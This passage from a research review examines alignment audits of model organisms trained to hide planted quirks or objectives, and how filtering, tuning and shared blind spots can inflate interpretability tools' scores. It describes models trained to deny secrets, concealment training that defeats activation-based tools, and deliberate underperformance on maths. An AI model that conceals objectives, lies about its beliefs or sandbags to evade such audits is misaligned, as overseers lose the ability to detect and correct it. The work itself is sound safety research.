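Finally, they gave the word lists and steered replies to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the organism had learned. With five further prompts to the models, the agent earned a grade of at least 2 out of 5 on 91% of the organisms. An agent without the word lists or steered replies did so on 39%, even with 50 prompts. For a false-fact organism, however, a grade of 2 requires only the topic, such as cake baking. Grades of 4 or more require specific details, and the two agents earned them on 30% and 1% of the organisms,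 respectively.

A builder who sees "cake" in such a list has therefore mainly confirmed the topic of her training texts, which she could have learned from her own files.

### Why the traces appear, and what removes them

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. To test this, they removed the shift by restoring the starting model's activations along that one direction. All three small models they tested then predicted their training documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better, which is what overfitting would produce. In the third, a Gemma model, replacing activations along unrelated directions also did harm, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

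Mixing ordinary web text into the training documents weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. But a small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when the researchers diluted the data. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while making sure the model still learns the objective.

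They also found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, leaves few or no such traces. A tool that does well on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore be detecting traces that models with accidental objectives lack.

### Matching how strongly models show a quirk

The Llama result makes the recipes harder to compare. If diluted training makes a planted behaviour harder to read, the behaviour may be better hidden or just weaker. Szablewski and colleagues designed *The Model Organism Lottery* to separate these possibilities.

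The researchers planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Six fine-tune a finished model on documents, conversations or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. This produced 61 models, including repeats with reshuffled or regenerated data.

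The seventh method, integrated training, comes closer to how a model might pick up a quirk by accident. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so the researchers could rerun its original preference training on about 378,000 pairs, with the quirk in less than 2.5% of the data. Gemma's data is not public, so they gave Gemma an additional round of OLMo's preference training and put the quirk in that round.

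For each quirk, the learning rate and the amount of data were adjusted until the models expressed the quirk at similar rates. On 435 test prompts, most models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The exceptions in the main comparison were the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which expressed the quirk in 24.4% and 23.4% of replies, compared with 30.6% for the integrated version. On prompts that should not trigger the quirk, it appeared in only 0.14% of replies on average.

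Models with the same quirk were matched on how often they expressed it, but the rates differed between quirks. The cake models expressed their quirk about 30% of the time, the Italian food models about 12% and the submarine models about 75%. Untrained OLMo already mentioned submarines on 20.7% of the military prompts, so training accounts for only part of the submarine models' rate.

### The same quirk, harder to find

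The researchers gave an activation oracle the activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks and asked it to describe them in general terms. A language model that did not know the quirk then guessed it from these descriptions. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time on average for the trained models, but only 10.8% for those with integrated training.

They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's replies. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up traits even from replies that seem unrelated to them. The students of trained teachers expressed their quirks about as often as the teachers did, but the oracle method correctly identified only 16.3% of those quirks. The figure was 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned from conversations, 21.7% for documents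 and 5.6% for preference pairs.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of fine-tuning texts leaves a mark on the teacher, and that the student never sees those texts. This is plausible but untested. Distillation does not always hide a quirk, since the tools could read it much more easily in students whose teachers had only received it as an instruction in their prompts. But some of those students also revealed the quirk in ordinary replies, which may explain the difference.

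Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it made the oracle method much less accurate in two and much more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The earlier study of narrow fine-tuning had found a reliable drop, but it kept the number of planted documents fixed and let the planted facts weaken. Holding the expression rate constant can take more planting. OLMo was trained on about 6,750 cake pairs in the mixed version of preference training and 2,688 in the unmixed one. Some of the earlier drop may therefore have come from weaker planting, but probably not all of it, because the traces also faded in models that lost fewer of their facts. The newer study is also flawed here, because about 36% of the dataset it used for most of its mixing consisted of duplicates.

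When the researchers regenerated the submarine data with a language model instead of adapting existing conversations, the resulting models were generally harder to interpret, although they mentioned submarines about as often as before.

The logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models show how erratic these differences can be. The last two columns of the table give the total probability the lens assigned to quirk-related words, averaged over token positions.

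| Training method | Expression rate | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the quirk is about 20 times as visible in the model trained on unmixed conversations as in the integrated model. One layer earlier, the quirk is harder to see in that model than in the other four. A builder who checked only one layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model, depending on which layer they chose.

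### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) results are weaker still. In the abstract of an earlier version, Szablewski and colleagues listed SAEs among the tools they had benchmarked. In the current version, they report the SAE results in an appendix because SAEs gave little valid signal.

The researchers ran a ready-made SAE on 12 of the Gemma models. They looked at the features that fine-tuning had made more active and calculated the share whose labels related to the quirk. To estimate how high this share could be by chance, they scored models with one quirk as if they had another. On general prompts, only one of the 12 models exceeded this chance threshold, with a share of 0.062 against a threshold of 0.057. That result is doubtful too, because each threshold is based on only seven scores.

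On prompts about military subjects, however, all five submarine models exceeded the threshold for features about submarines. An auditor would first have to discover that military subjects matter, but the builder already knows, so an SAE can be more useful to her than to the auditor. She still needs the starting model for comparison, because untrained Gemma also exceeded the threshold when the researchers looked at the most active features without subtracting Gemma's own activity.

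All of these models have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. Larger models with more sophisticated objectives might store them differently, and the researchers call testing such models an important next step. They also altered only one stage of OLMo's training, and expect a quirk planted earlier to be harder to find. *AuditBench* addresses some of these limitations by using a larger base model and more worrying behaviours.

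### What AuditBench found about tools

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 main AuditBench models by planting each of 14 behaviours with either documents or conversations, then applying either the weaker or the stricter concealment training. This produced four groups of 14 models. An auditor who could only chat with the target identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool used a helper model rather than reading activations. The helper wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and this raised the auditor's success rate to 58.0%. The rate still depended on how the target was trained. It was 86.6% and 82.6% for the two groups trained on documents, which leaves an average of only about 31% for the groups trained on conversations. A model that has learned from documents may well reproduce something like them when it continues plain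 text.

On average, the five tools that read or alter activations helped only on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, success stayed at about 34%. With the stricter concealment training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

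The builders trained concealment as a separate addition to the weights and froze the weights that carried the planted behaviour. The two groups of document-trained models therefore share the original planting, yet internal tools helped auditors with one group and hindered them with the other. Concealment training may also have changed the behaviour, because it included more demonstrations of that behaviour. The builders did not equalise how often models trained with different recipes showed the behaviour, so some groups may have been easier to audit because they showed it more often.

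The averages also hide some successes. Auditors found one document-trained model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle.

An audit score depends on the auditor as well as the tool. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE found a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming. The auditors learned little from it and asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A builder who knew the answer key would probably have counted the same feature as confirmation, so her check can succeed on a model where auditors with the same tool fail.

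### Damage to the rest of the model

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the differences between recipes. They reran the activation oracle and logit lens on 19 of the *Lottery*'s OLMo models and compared the results with how well each model had kept its general abilities. The logit lens worked better on models with higher scores on the MMLU exam (a correlation of 0.76), so among these models, the quirk was easier to read in those that training had damaged less.

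*Pando* (2026) tests interpretability tools on models with planted decision rules, such as when to buy a car. It makes a common argument about negative results, that if tools struggle in such a simple and favourable setting, they are unlikely to succeed on real models. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with preference pairs instead of the original supervised fine-tuning, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The argument is weaker if the original fine-tuning damaged the models and made them harder to interpret, because some of the tools' failures would then come from that damage and would not carry over to undamaged models.

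These are only correlations, and their direction varies. Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with planted medical biases. A lens revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

### Which models would a filter keep?

Suppose a builder makes the five submarine models in the table and keeps only those that score at least 0.1 in the last layer. She keeps both conversation-trained models and the one trained on unmixed preference pairs. If she instead uses the second-to-last layer, with a threshold of 0.05, she keeps the two models fine-tuned on preference pairs and discards both conversation-trained ones.

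Either way, she discards the integrated model. It brings up submarines at least as often as the others, so the key "mentions submarines in military discussions" is at least as true of it. Its training also comes closest to how a real model might acquire such a habit. A builder who requires her models to pass an internal check will tend to discard models like this one and keep those whose recipe happens to suit her tool. Even if she never deliberately discards a model, she will end up with one that suits her tool if she keeps revising her recipe until the tool finds the objective.

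The builder might be right to discard those models, though. Models that show a quirk equally often may still have learned different things. One recipe could plant a real preference for Italian food, and another a habit of naming Italian dishes. If the answer key lists a preference, a tool that finds it in only the first model is correct, and the builder is right to discard the second.

The *Lottery* cannot rule this out, because it verified only behaviour. But its results make this an unlikely explanation for most of the variation. If the tools were detecting how deeply a model had internalised its quirk, they should produce roughly the same ranking of recipes. Instead, the ranking changes with the quirk, the base model and the tool, and for the submarine models it changes between neighbouring layers of the same network. Chance in training is not a good explanation either, since reshuffling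 the data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would also help them find natural ones. The integrated models are the closest to a natural case in these experiments, and the activation oracle did poorly on them. If that holds for larger models, a builder who filters organisms with such a tool is discarding the ones most useful for learning how the tool performs on a model with a natural objective.

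## When does checking the key make an audit score circular?

A builder who filters her models with an internal check changes the set of models on which she later scores auditors. Medical researchers have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, because they also score a test against a second source of truth that may depend on the test.

### Two biases from medical testing

Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease. They call the test under study the index test. In an alignment audit, the auditor's tool corresponds to the index test, the models to the patients and the answer key to the reference standard.

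Incorporation bias is the error of scoring a test against a reference standard that the test helped to set. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the surgeons operated, but surgeons look at the X-ray before they decide, so the X-ray appears more accurate than it is. The paper finds a more extreme case in three studies of how police evaluate people for drug influence. In all three, a field sobriety test was both the test being evaluated and the reference standard for impairment.

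*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that incorporation bias raises both sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a test identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. It also describes a milder, related bias called diagnostic review bias, in which a radiologist who knows that the index test was positive may search the reference scan more carefully for disease.

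Verification bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard to only some of the patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as its example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold. If no man below the threshold had a biopsy, every confirmed cancer would be in a man with a positive PSA test, so the test's measured sensitivity would be 100%, however many cancers it had missed. Its measured specificity would be zero, because every man confirmed as healthy would also have tested positive. Real studies are rarely this extreme, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* confirms that the bias makes sensitivity too high and specificity too low.

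Sometimes researchers verify every patient's diagnosis, but by different methods. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, doctors examined breast tissue under the microscope only if earlier tests were positive, and otherwise relied on follow-up imaging. The researchers called estimates that ignored this difference naive and applied methods to correct them. A builder would have the same problem if she confirmed some keys with an SAE and relied on counting behaviour wherever the SAE found nothing. This bias can raise or lower a score.

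These biases are common even in medicine. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, and in 10 of them the comparison test was also part of the reference standard. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Reviewers now use standard questionnaires to look for such errors. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, for example, asks whether researchers interpreted the reference standard without knowing the index test's results, and whether every patient received a reference standard. Its successor, *QUADAS-3* (2026), has reviewers judge each estimate of accuracy separately instead of the study as a whole. That would suit audits too, since one tool's score can be fair and another's inflated on the same set of models.

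An internal check can distort an audit score when:

- the tool's own finding helps determine what the key says;
- the tool, or a close relative of it, decides which models the builder keeps;
- the builder tunes the tool on models whose keys she knows;
- the tool and the check share training data or blind spots.

An audit score is strictly circular only if the answer key depends on the tool's own findings, because the tool is then partly compared with itself. Selection, tuning and shared blind spots can also inflate a score, even if the builder wrote the key without using the tool.

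### A key that the tool helped to write

Suppose the replication team had run no behavioural tests and had written "pursues high scores from reward models" in their key only because SAE feature 30277 was active on both the biases and the planted documents. An auditor with the same SAE would find the same feature, draw the same conclusion and get full marks, even if the feature really responds to technical text and both the team and the auditor are wrong.

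The actual replication does not have this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the feature both as a sign of an internal connection and as a promising lead for auditors, but their answer key is based on what they trained the model to do and on the held-out biases. They also ran no auditing game, so the feature could not have inflated a score.

Audit scores would become circular if someone later used the feature to conclude that the model pursues high scores, rather than just acting out habits from its documents, and then scored SAE-equipped auditors against a key based on that conclusion.

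A tool can also influence a key indirectly, much as in diagnostic review bias. For example, a builder might notice an SAE feature about politics, write fifty political prompts, find that her model has a slant and add it to the key. The slant is real, so the key is now more accurate, but it is also less independent of SAEs. Auditors who use SAEs will get credit for finding a behaviour that is in the key only because an SAE feature led her to test for it, while behaviours that only another tool would have revealed are still missing. She may still be right to add the slant if she cares more about the model than about comparing tools.

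AuditBench faced a similar choice after finding that some models were writing the user's next message. It removed the fault instead of adding it to the keys, so no tool got credit for finding it.

### A tool that decides which models are kept

Suppose a builder trains 100 models to pursue an objective, and 80 of them internalise it. She does not know which 80, so she runs an internal check and keeps the models that pass. The check passes 48 of the 80 and, by mistake, 2 of the other 20. She now has 50 models, each recorded in the key as pursuing the objective.

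She then scores two tools. One is related to the check, for example because both read the same layer. It reports the objective in 90% of the models that the check passed, whether or not they have it, but in only 10% of the 32 that the check missed. Its true detection rate, over all 80 models with the objective, is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 48 + 0.10 \times 32}{80} = \frac{46.4}{80} = 58\%$$

On the 50 models she kept, however, it scores 90%.

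The other tool works in an unrelated way. It also detects 58% of the models with the objective, but it does equally well on those that the check passed and those that it missed. It correctly reports nothing in the two models that the builder kept by mistake, which costs it marks, because the key says that the objective is there. It scores

$$\frac{0.58 \times 48 + 0}{50} \approx 56\%$$

The table adds a better unrelated tool, with a true detection rate of 80%. The last column gives the scores if the builder had kept all 100 models and assumed that every one had the objective. Those scores are correct only if no tool gives a false alarm on the 18 rejected models that lack the objective.

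| Tool | True detection rate | Score on the 50 kept models | Score on all 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the check | 58% | 90% | 48% |
| Unrelated | 58% | 56% | 46% |
| Better unrelated | 80% | 77% | 64% |

On the filtered models, the related tool scores higher than a much better unrelated tool. An unrelated tool would need a true detection rate of almost 94% to match the related tool's score.

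The builder had a good reason to filter. Without the check, her key is wrong about 20 models, and every tool loses marks for failing to find something that isn't there. Filtering brings the unrelated tool's score close to its true rate, but it overstates the related tool's score by 32 points. If she only wanted to rank the two tools, she would have done better not to filter in this example.

A short formula shows what the inflation depends on. Let $c$ be the share of models with the objective that pass the check. Let $a$ be the tool's detection rate on those models and $b$ its rate on the ones that the check missed. If we ignore the models that she kept by mistake, the tool's score is $a$ and its true rate is $ca + (1-c)b$, so

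$$\text{inflation} = a - \big[ca + (1-c)b\big] = (1-c)(a-b)$$

In the example this is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The score is not inflated if the check misses nothing, or if the tool does equally well on the models the check passed and the ones it missed. If a builder instead discards the models easiest for a tool to read, $a$ is smaller than $b$ and the tool's score is too low.

Now suppose the check and the tool are the same instrument, used in the same way. Then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the tool scores 100% whatever its true rate is. The score is as uninformative as it would be under incorporation bias, though this is a different problem because the tool did not write the key, and the key for each model may be right.

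The builder cannot calculate the inflation from the kept models alone, because $b$ depends on the models she discarded. Medical statisticians have methods for correcting verification bias, but the simulation study that used the PSA example found them inadequate when there are few false negatives. A builder who discards every model that fails her check keeps none of the check's false negatives.

There is no sign that the AuditBench team selected models in this way. The benchmark has a model for every combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment training, so the team did not drop individual models that were hard to read, though they could have dropped a whole behaviour earlier. They compared the activations of three retrained models with those of the starting model to look for side effects. They found some, such as a tendency to invent facts about PRISM-4 that the model could not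 know, but kept the models.

### A tool tuned on models with known keys

AuditBench is a better example of the effects of tuning. An SAE produces far too much output for an auditor to read, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it. They took the 50 most active features at each token and had a language model remove those about grammar or formatting. The model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the features at each token fitted a common theme, and they discarded tokens rated below 0.4.

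The team chose 0.4 by trying values from 0 to 1 on 12 of the benchmark's own models. At each value, a language model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether the remaining features would help an auditor find it. They used the same 12 models to choose the strength of their steering vectors and a cutoff for the logit lens.

Choosing settings in advance on a few models is much better than choosing them after seeing the final scores, which is how 16 of the 18 neonatal sepsis studies chose their cutoffs. But the 12 models used to choose the settings stayed in the benchmark. The average scores cover all 56 models, and the team does not report averages without the 12. It does publish results for each model, so readers could calculate those averages themselves.

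The 12 models cover six of the 14 behaviours, planted by either documents or conversations, and all had the weaker concealment training. The document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation fits this description. On that model, the SAE raised auditors' success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The team presents it as a case study of how SAEs can help, but it appears to be one of the models on which they tuned the SAE tool.

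The team's other case study does not have this problem. It concerns the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that is not among the six. Auditors found it with a tool that makes the model write the user's messages, in which the user often said they worked at Anthropic.

How much could the tuning have raised the averages? The 12 models are about a fifth of the benchmark, so an extra 20 points on each of them would add only about 4 points overall. But they make up 6 of the 14 document-trained models with weaker concealment training, the one group in which internal tools clearly helped on average. The gain there was 6.7 points. Tuning could account for all of it if it had added about 16 points on those six models:

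$$6.7 \times \frac{14}{6} \approx 15.6$$

There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The conversation-trained group with weaker concealment training also contains six of the tuning models, yet internal tools made little difference there. A single threshold is hard to fit closely to six different behaviours, although the team also used the 12 models to compare tool designs. The SAE and the logit lens helped little in any group, even though the team had tuned both.

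Still, the tuning makes one of the benchmark's findings harder to interpret. Internal tools lowered success on models with the stricter concealment training, and the team infers that the tools' usefulness depends heavily on how a model was trained. But none of the 12 models used for tuning had the stricter training, so part of the difference could come from using the tools on a kind of model they weren't tuned for.

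Some of the tools that use no activations also include information about the keys. The most successful ones rely on a helper model, whose instructions describe the planted behaviour as not toxic but related to general worries about AI safety and alignment. This description is true of the benchmark's behaviours as a group and is more specific than the auditor's own instructions. This small hint favours the tools that beat the SAE.

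None of this is strictly circular, because the keys would have been the same whatever the tools had found. Tuning comes closest when a builder trains a probe on labels from the key and then scores it on the same models, because the training itself makes the probe agree with the key.

### Shared data and shared blind spots

Even a check that uses a different tool may not be independent. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* examines AI systems that detect inflammation around tooth roots on X-rays. In some studies, the reference standard is an expert's reading of the same X-ray. If the inflammation is not visible on the X-ray, the AI and the expert will both miss it, and the study will count this as agreement.

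The review distinguishes three properties of a reference standard that people often confuse. A standard is independent if nobody used data from the test being evaluated to set it. It is accurate if it is usually right. It has construct validity if it measures what the researchers claim to detect. A three-dimensional scan read by someone who has not seen the X-ray is independent, but such scans detect only about 90% of the disease found in tissue. An expert's reading of the X-ray is an adequate standard for the claim that an AI finds what experts find on X-rays, but not for the claim that it detects the disease.

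The same distinctions apply to answer keys. The AuditBench keys are independent of the tools, and most of them describe behaviour. They are adequate for the claim that a tool helps auditors find planted behaviours, but they lack construct validity for the claim that it reveals hidden objectives, however accurately they describe what the models do.

When a builder and her auditors share a blind spot, discarding models that fail the builder's check can inflate audit scores. Suppose she plants a violent objective and checks for it with the Goodfire SAE, which lacks some features for harmful content. The check may well find nothing, so she discards the model. Auditors who use the same SAE would have missed the objective too, but they are never tested on that model, so their scores don't drop.

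Two tools can also share a false alarm. A model that has read thousands of documents about reward models may show traces of the topic in its activations even if it has no related goal. If the builder's logit lens and the auditor's activation oracle both pick up these traces, both people may conclude that the model seeks high scores. Their agreement looks like confirmation because they used different tools and neither saw the other's results.

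A tool can also be trained on the same documents used to plant the objective, as the SAE was in the original auditing game. This doesn't make the key less accurate, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how well an SAE would work on a model with an accidental objective, for which no such documents exist.

AuditBench has a less obvious overlap, because Claude models wrote the training texts and the scenarios for the behavioural check and also acted as auditor and judge. If Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of situation, the check and the audit may both miss what a planted behaviour does there. This probably affects most of the tools similarly, so it is more likely to distort their absolute scores than their ranking.

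### Secrets that are fixed by construction

A builder can avoid some of these problems by planting something simpler than an objective. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three models to use information while denying that they have it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another answers as if it knows the user's gender. The third follows instructions encoded in Base64 but will not reveal what they say.

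The answer key is the word, the gender or the instruction itself. The researchers chose it before training, and no tool's findings could change it.

The researchers still had to check that the models had learned their secrets, and they did this using only the models' behaviour. They asked the secret-word model to think of any word and give a hint, and a language model rated how clearly the hint pointed to the planted word. They gave the gender model 400 questions, each with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained models did far better than untrained ones, and about as well as untrained models that had been told the secret in the prompt.

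The researchers tuned their tools on a validation set and scored them on other prompts. This helps, but tuning and scoring on separate models would protect better, because a setting that suits a model on one set of prompts will often suit it on another.

They also ran a control for a different worry, that a tool's output might help an auditor guess the answer even if it contains no information about the trained model. They gave the auditor, a small language model, the output of the same tool applied to the untrained model. The table shows the results for written descriptions of SAE features. The figures for the word and the gender are the percentage of correct guesses, and those for the instruction rate how close the best of five guesses came, out of 100.

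| Secret | No tool | SAE on the trained model | SAE on the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 42.1 | 62.4 | 19.0 |
| User's gender | 51.8 | 85.4 | 50.0 |
| Encoded instruction | 23.7 | 19.9 | 6.0 |

The SAE helped the auditor guess the word and the gender only when applied to the trained model, so the improvement came from something training added. It did not help with the encoded instruction. The untrained model's features made the auditor worse at guessing the word, presumably because they led it to pursue irrelevant subjects.

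The study also shows how an internal check could reject a correctly trained model. Using the logit lens, the auditor guessed the secret word correctly 84.0% of the time when someone asked the model for a hint, but 4.1% of the time when someone demanded the word outright. The model has to draw on the word to give a hint, but it can refuse a demand without drawing on it. A builder who ran the logit lens only on refusals might have concluded that the model had never learned the secret.

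However, an independent key does not guarantee a realistic score. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The keys were correct, but this training biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made internal tools unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material.

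The secret-word design is hard to extend to objectives. If a model consistently hints at gold, "gold" is the correct answer regardless of why it does so. But the builder's choice of training data does not settle whether a model pursues high scores, so she needs more evidence. If she looks for it inside the model, she may introduce the biases that the secret-word design avoids.

### How often has this happened?

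No tool's finding determined the key in the replication, AuditBench or the secret-knowledge study. In related work, the lie-detection study by Cooney, Africa and Irving comes closest to incorporation bias, because its check on the models' beliefs favours any detector that reads the models' written reasoning.

A handful of projects is too few to estimate how common strict circularity is. Some of the relevant decisions may also go unreported, because a builder who tries several recipes and keeps the one that gives a clear SAE feature may think of this as ordinary debugging.

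So far, the documented problem is that tools are scored on models that were also used to tune them, which is milder than strict circularity. Strict circularity would become more likely if builders began to write keys about what their models pursue. Behavioural tests often don't settle that question, so builders would then have to get the answer from an internal tool.

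## How can a key be checked independently of the tools being scored?

A builder who wants to claim that her model pursues an objective needs evidence that doesn't come from the tools she will later score. An obvious source is the reasoning that some recent models write out before they reply.

### Reading the hidden belief in a model's reasoning

*Did you lie?* checked 13 model organisms using their written reasoning. Each organism reasons openly about its hidden behaviour and then denies it in the reply. One of them treats every user as a woman. When a user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing. It then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

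To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, including an order to reason about it openly. They gave these instructions to an ordinary Qwen model, collected its reasoning and replies on about 2,000 questions, and had another language model make small corrections. They then trained the same Qwen model on the corrected text, leaving out the instructions. Of the seven behaviours, four were adapted from AuditBench, two were fixed beliefs about the user's gender, and one was a habit of making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English.

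With two versions of Qwen, that would have made 14 models. The researchers excluded one AuditBench-type model because it did not lie consistently enough to supply training examples for the lie detectors. This also removed a model that would have been hard for those detectors.

They avoided Llama 3.3 70B, the base of the replication model and of AuditBench, partly because its reports about itself are unreliable. When asked whether it had an objective to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly, untrained Llama answered yes, while the finished replication model answered no. Untrained Llama also confessed to the four AuditBench behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the untrained Qwen models.

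The researchers verified the organisms' beliefs mainly by discarding any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had trained the models to write such reasoning. A model could have learned to write "the user is female" without the thought affecting what it does.

They therefore also tested the gender and maths models on new kinds of question that don't ask about the belief but whose answers could depend on it. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing between the masculine and feminine forms. The gender models assumed the planted gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The maths figure still depends on reading the models' reasoning, but a feminine ending in a French translation is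 evidence from the reply itself.

### How the lie detectors scored

The researchers tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning as text. The Apollo probe is trained on the model's activations on true and false statements, under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?". The third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy and AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. On both measures, guessing scores 0.5.

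| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on the trained organisms, so they rank lies above honest replies about equally well. The Apollo probe's lower accuracy therefore seems to come largely from its threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary requests.

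A fourth detector, a language model that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers' check gave it an advantage.

The other three scores are easier to trust. The activations during a reply can carry traces of the reasoning before it, which should have helped the probes, but they still scored poorly. When the researchers put the gender instructions in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its lower score on the trained gender models probably comes from the fine-tuning.

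A model's written reasoning is a useful check when the tools being scored don't depend on it, but relying on it limits the kind of model a builder can use. If a model writes down its objective whenever it acts on it, the objective is hidden only from people who can't see the reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that if all the labels come from reasoning, any deception the model doesn't write down is labeled "honest". Nobody could then tell whether a tool detects deception in general or only deception the model has written down.

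Suppose the builder of the chocolate model trains it to write "the graders like chocolate, so I'll add some". If she later reads this sentence in the model's reasoning, she has only found her own training text. To support the pursuit claim, she needs to see the model reason from a grader preference she never trained it on, and act on it.

### Models with a known mechanism

A builder can get a more certain key by writing the mechanism first and then making a model that carries it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) without any training. One program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model stores whether each letter is an "x" in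 one dimension of its activations and the running fraction in another, so an interpretability tool that gives a different account of this model is wrong.

Compiled models don't look much like trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression step to squeeze the activations into fewer dimensions. One of these models sorts numbers. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations at each layer no longer closely matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity, so the compiler's description was no longer an exact answer key. After even this small amount of training, the builders were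 in the same position as someone who plants an objective, because their model behaved correctly but might work differently from how they intended.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this by checking the mechanism throughout training. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to carry out the mechanisms of compiled models. During training, they ran a model on one input while replacing one component's activations with those from another input. For example, they might run the letter-counting model on "aacc" but insert the "this letter is an x" values from "xacx". Under the program, the model should then give the answers for "xacx", and training penalises it for giving anything else.

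An earlier version of this method had left components outside the intended mechanism free to influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty:

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)\big)$$

$y_b$ is the correct output for input $b$, and $V$ is a component that should not affect the output. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output of model $M$ on $b$ when we replace $V$'s activations with those from another input $s$. The loss is low only if the output is still correct after this replacement.

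They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. But when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the mechanism affected the answer. They say the keys may therefore not be entirely correct, though researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as an unreliable test.

An accurate key also doesn't guarantee fair scores. Gupta and colleagues used the models to compare tools that search for the components responsible for a behaviour. They found a clear difference between two of these tools, which earlier studies had not shown. But the models had unusually small gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a weight or activation changes slightly. The researchers think the models' training may have caused this, and that the small gradients could explain why two gradient-based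 tools did worse.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses these models to test language-model agents as well. It labels 163 components from 84 of the models with their roles, then scores agents on how well they explain what each component does.

Each of these models carries out one small algorithm, such as counting or sorting, so they are all far from a language model with an objective. Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders because the models have too few features for a meaningful result. An objective such as "seeks high scores from its graders" is much harder to write as a program, since the model would have to recognise graders, contain information about what they reward and apply it to any request. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. They recommend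 treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a tool, and a tool that meets it may still fail on larger models.

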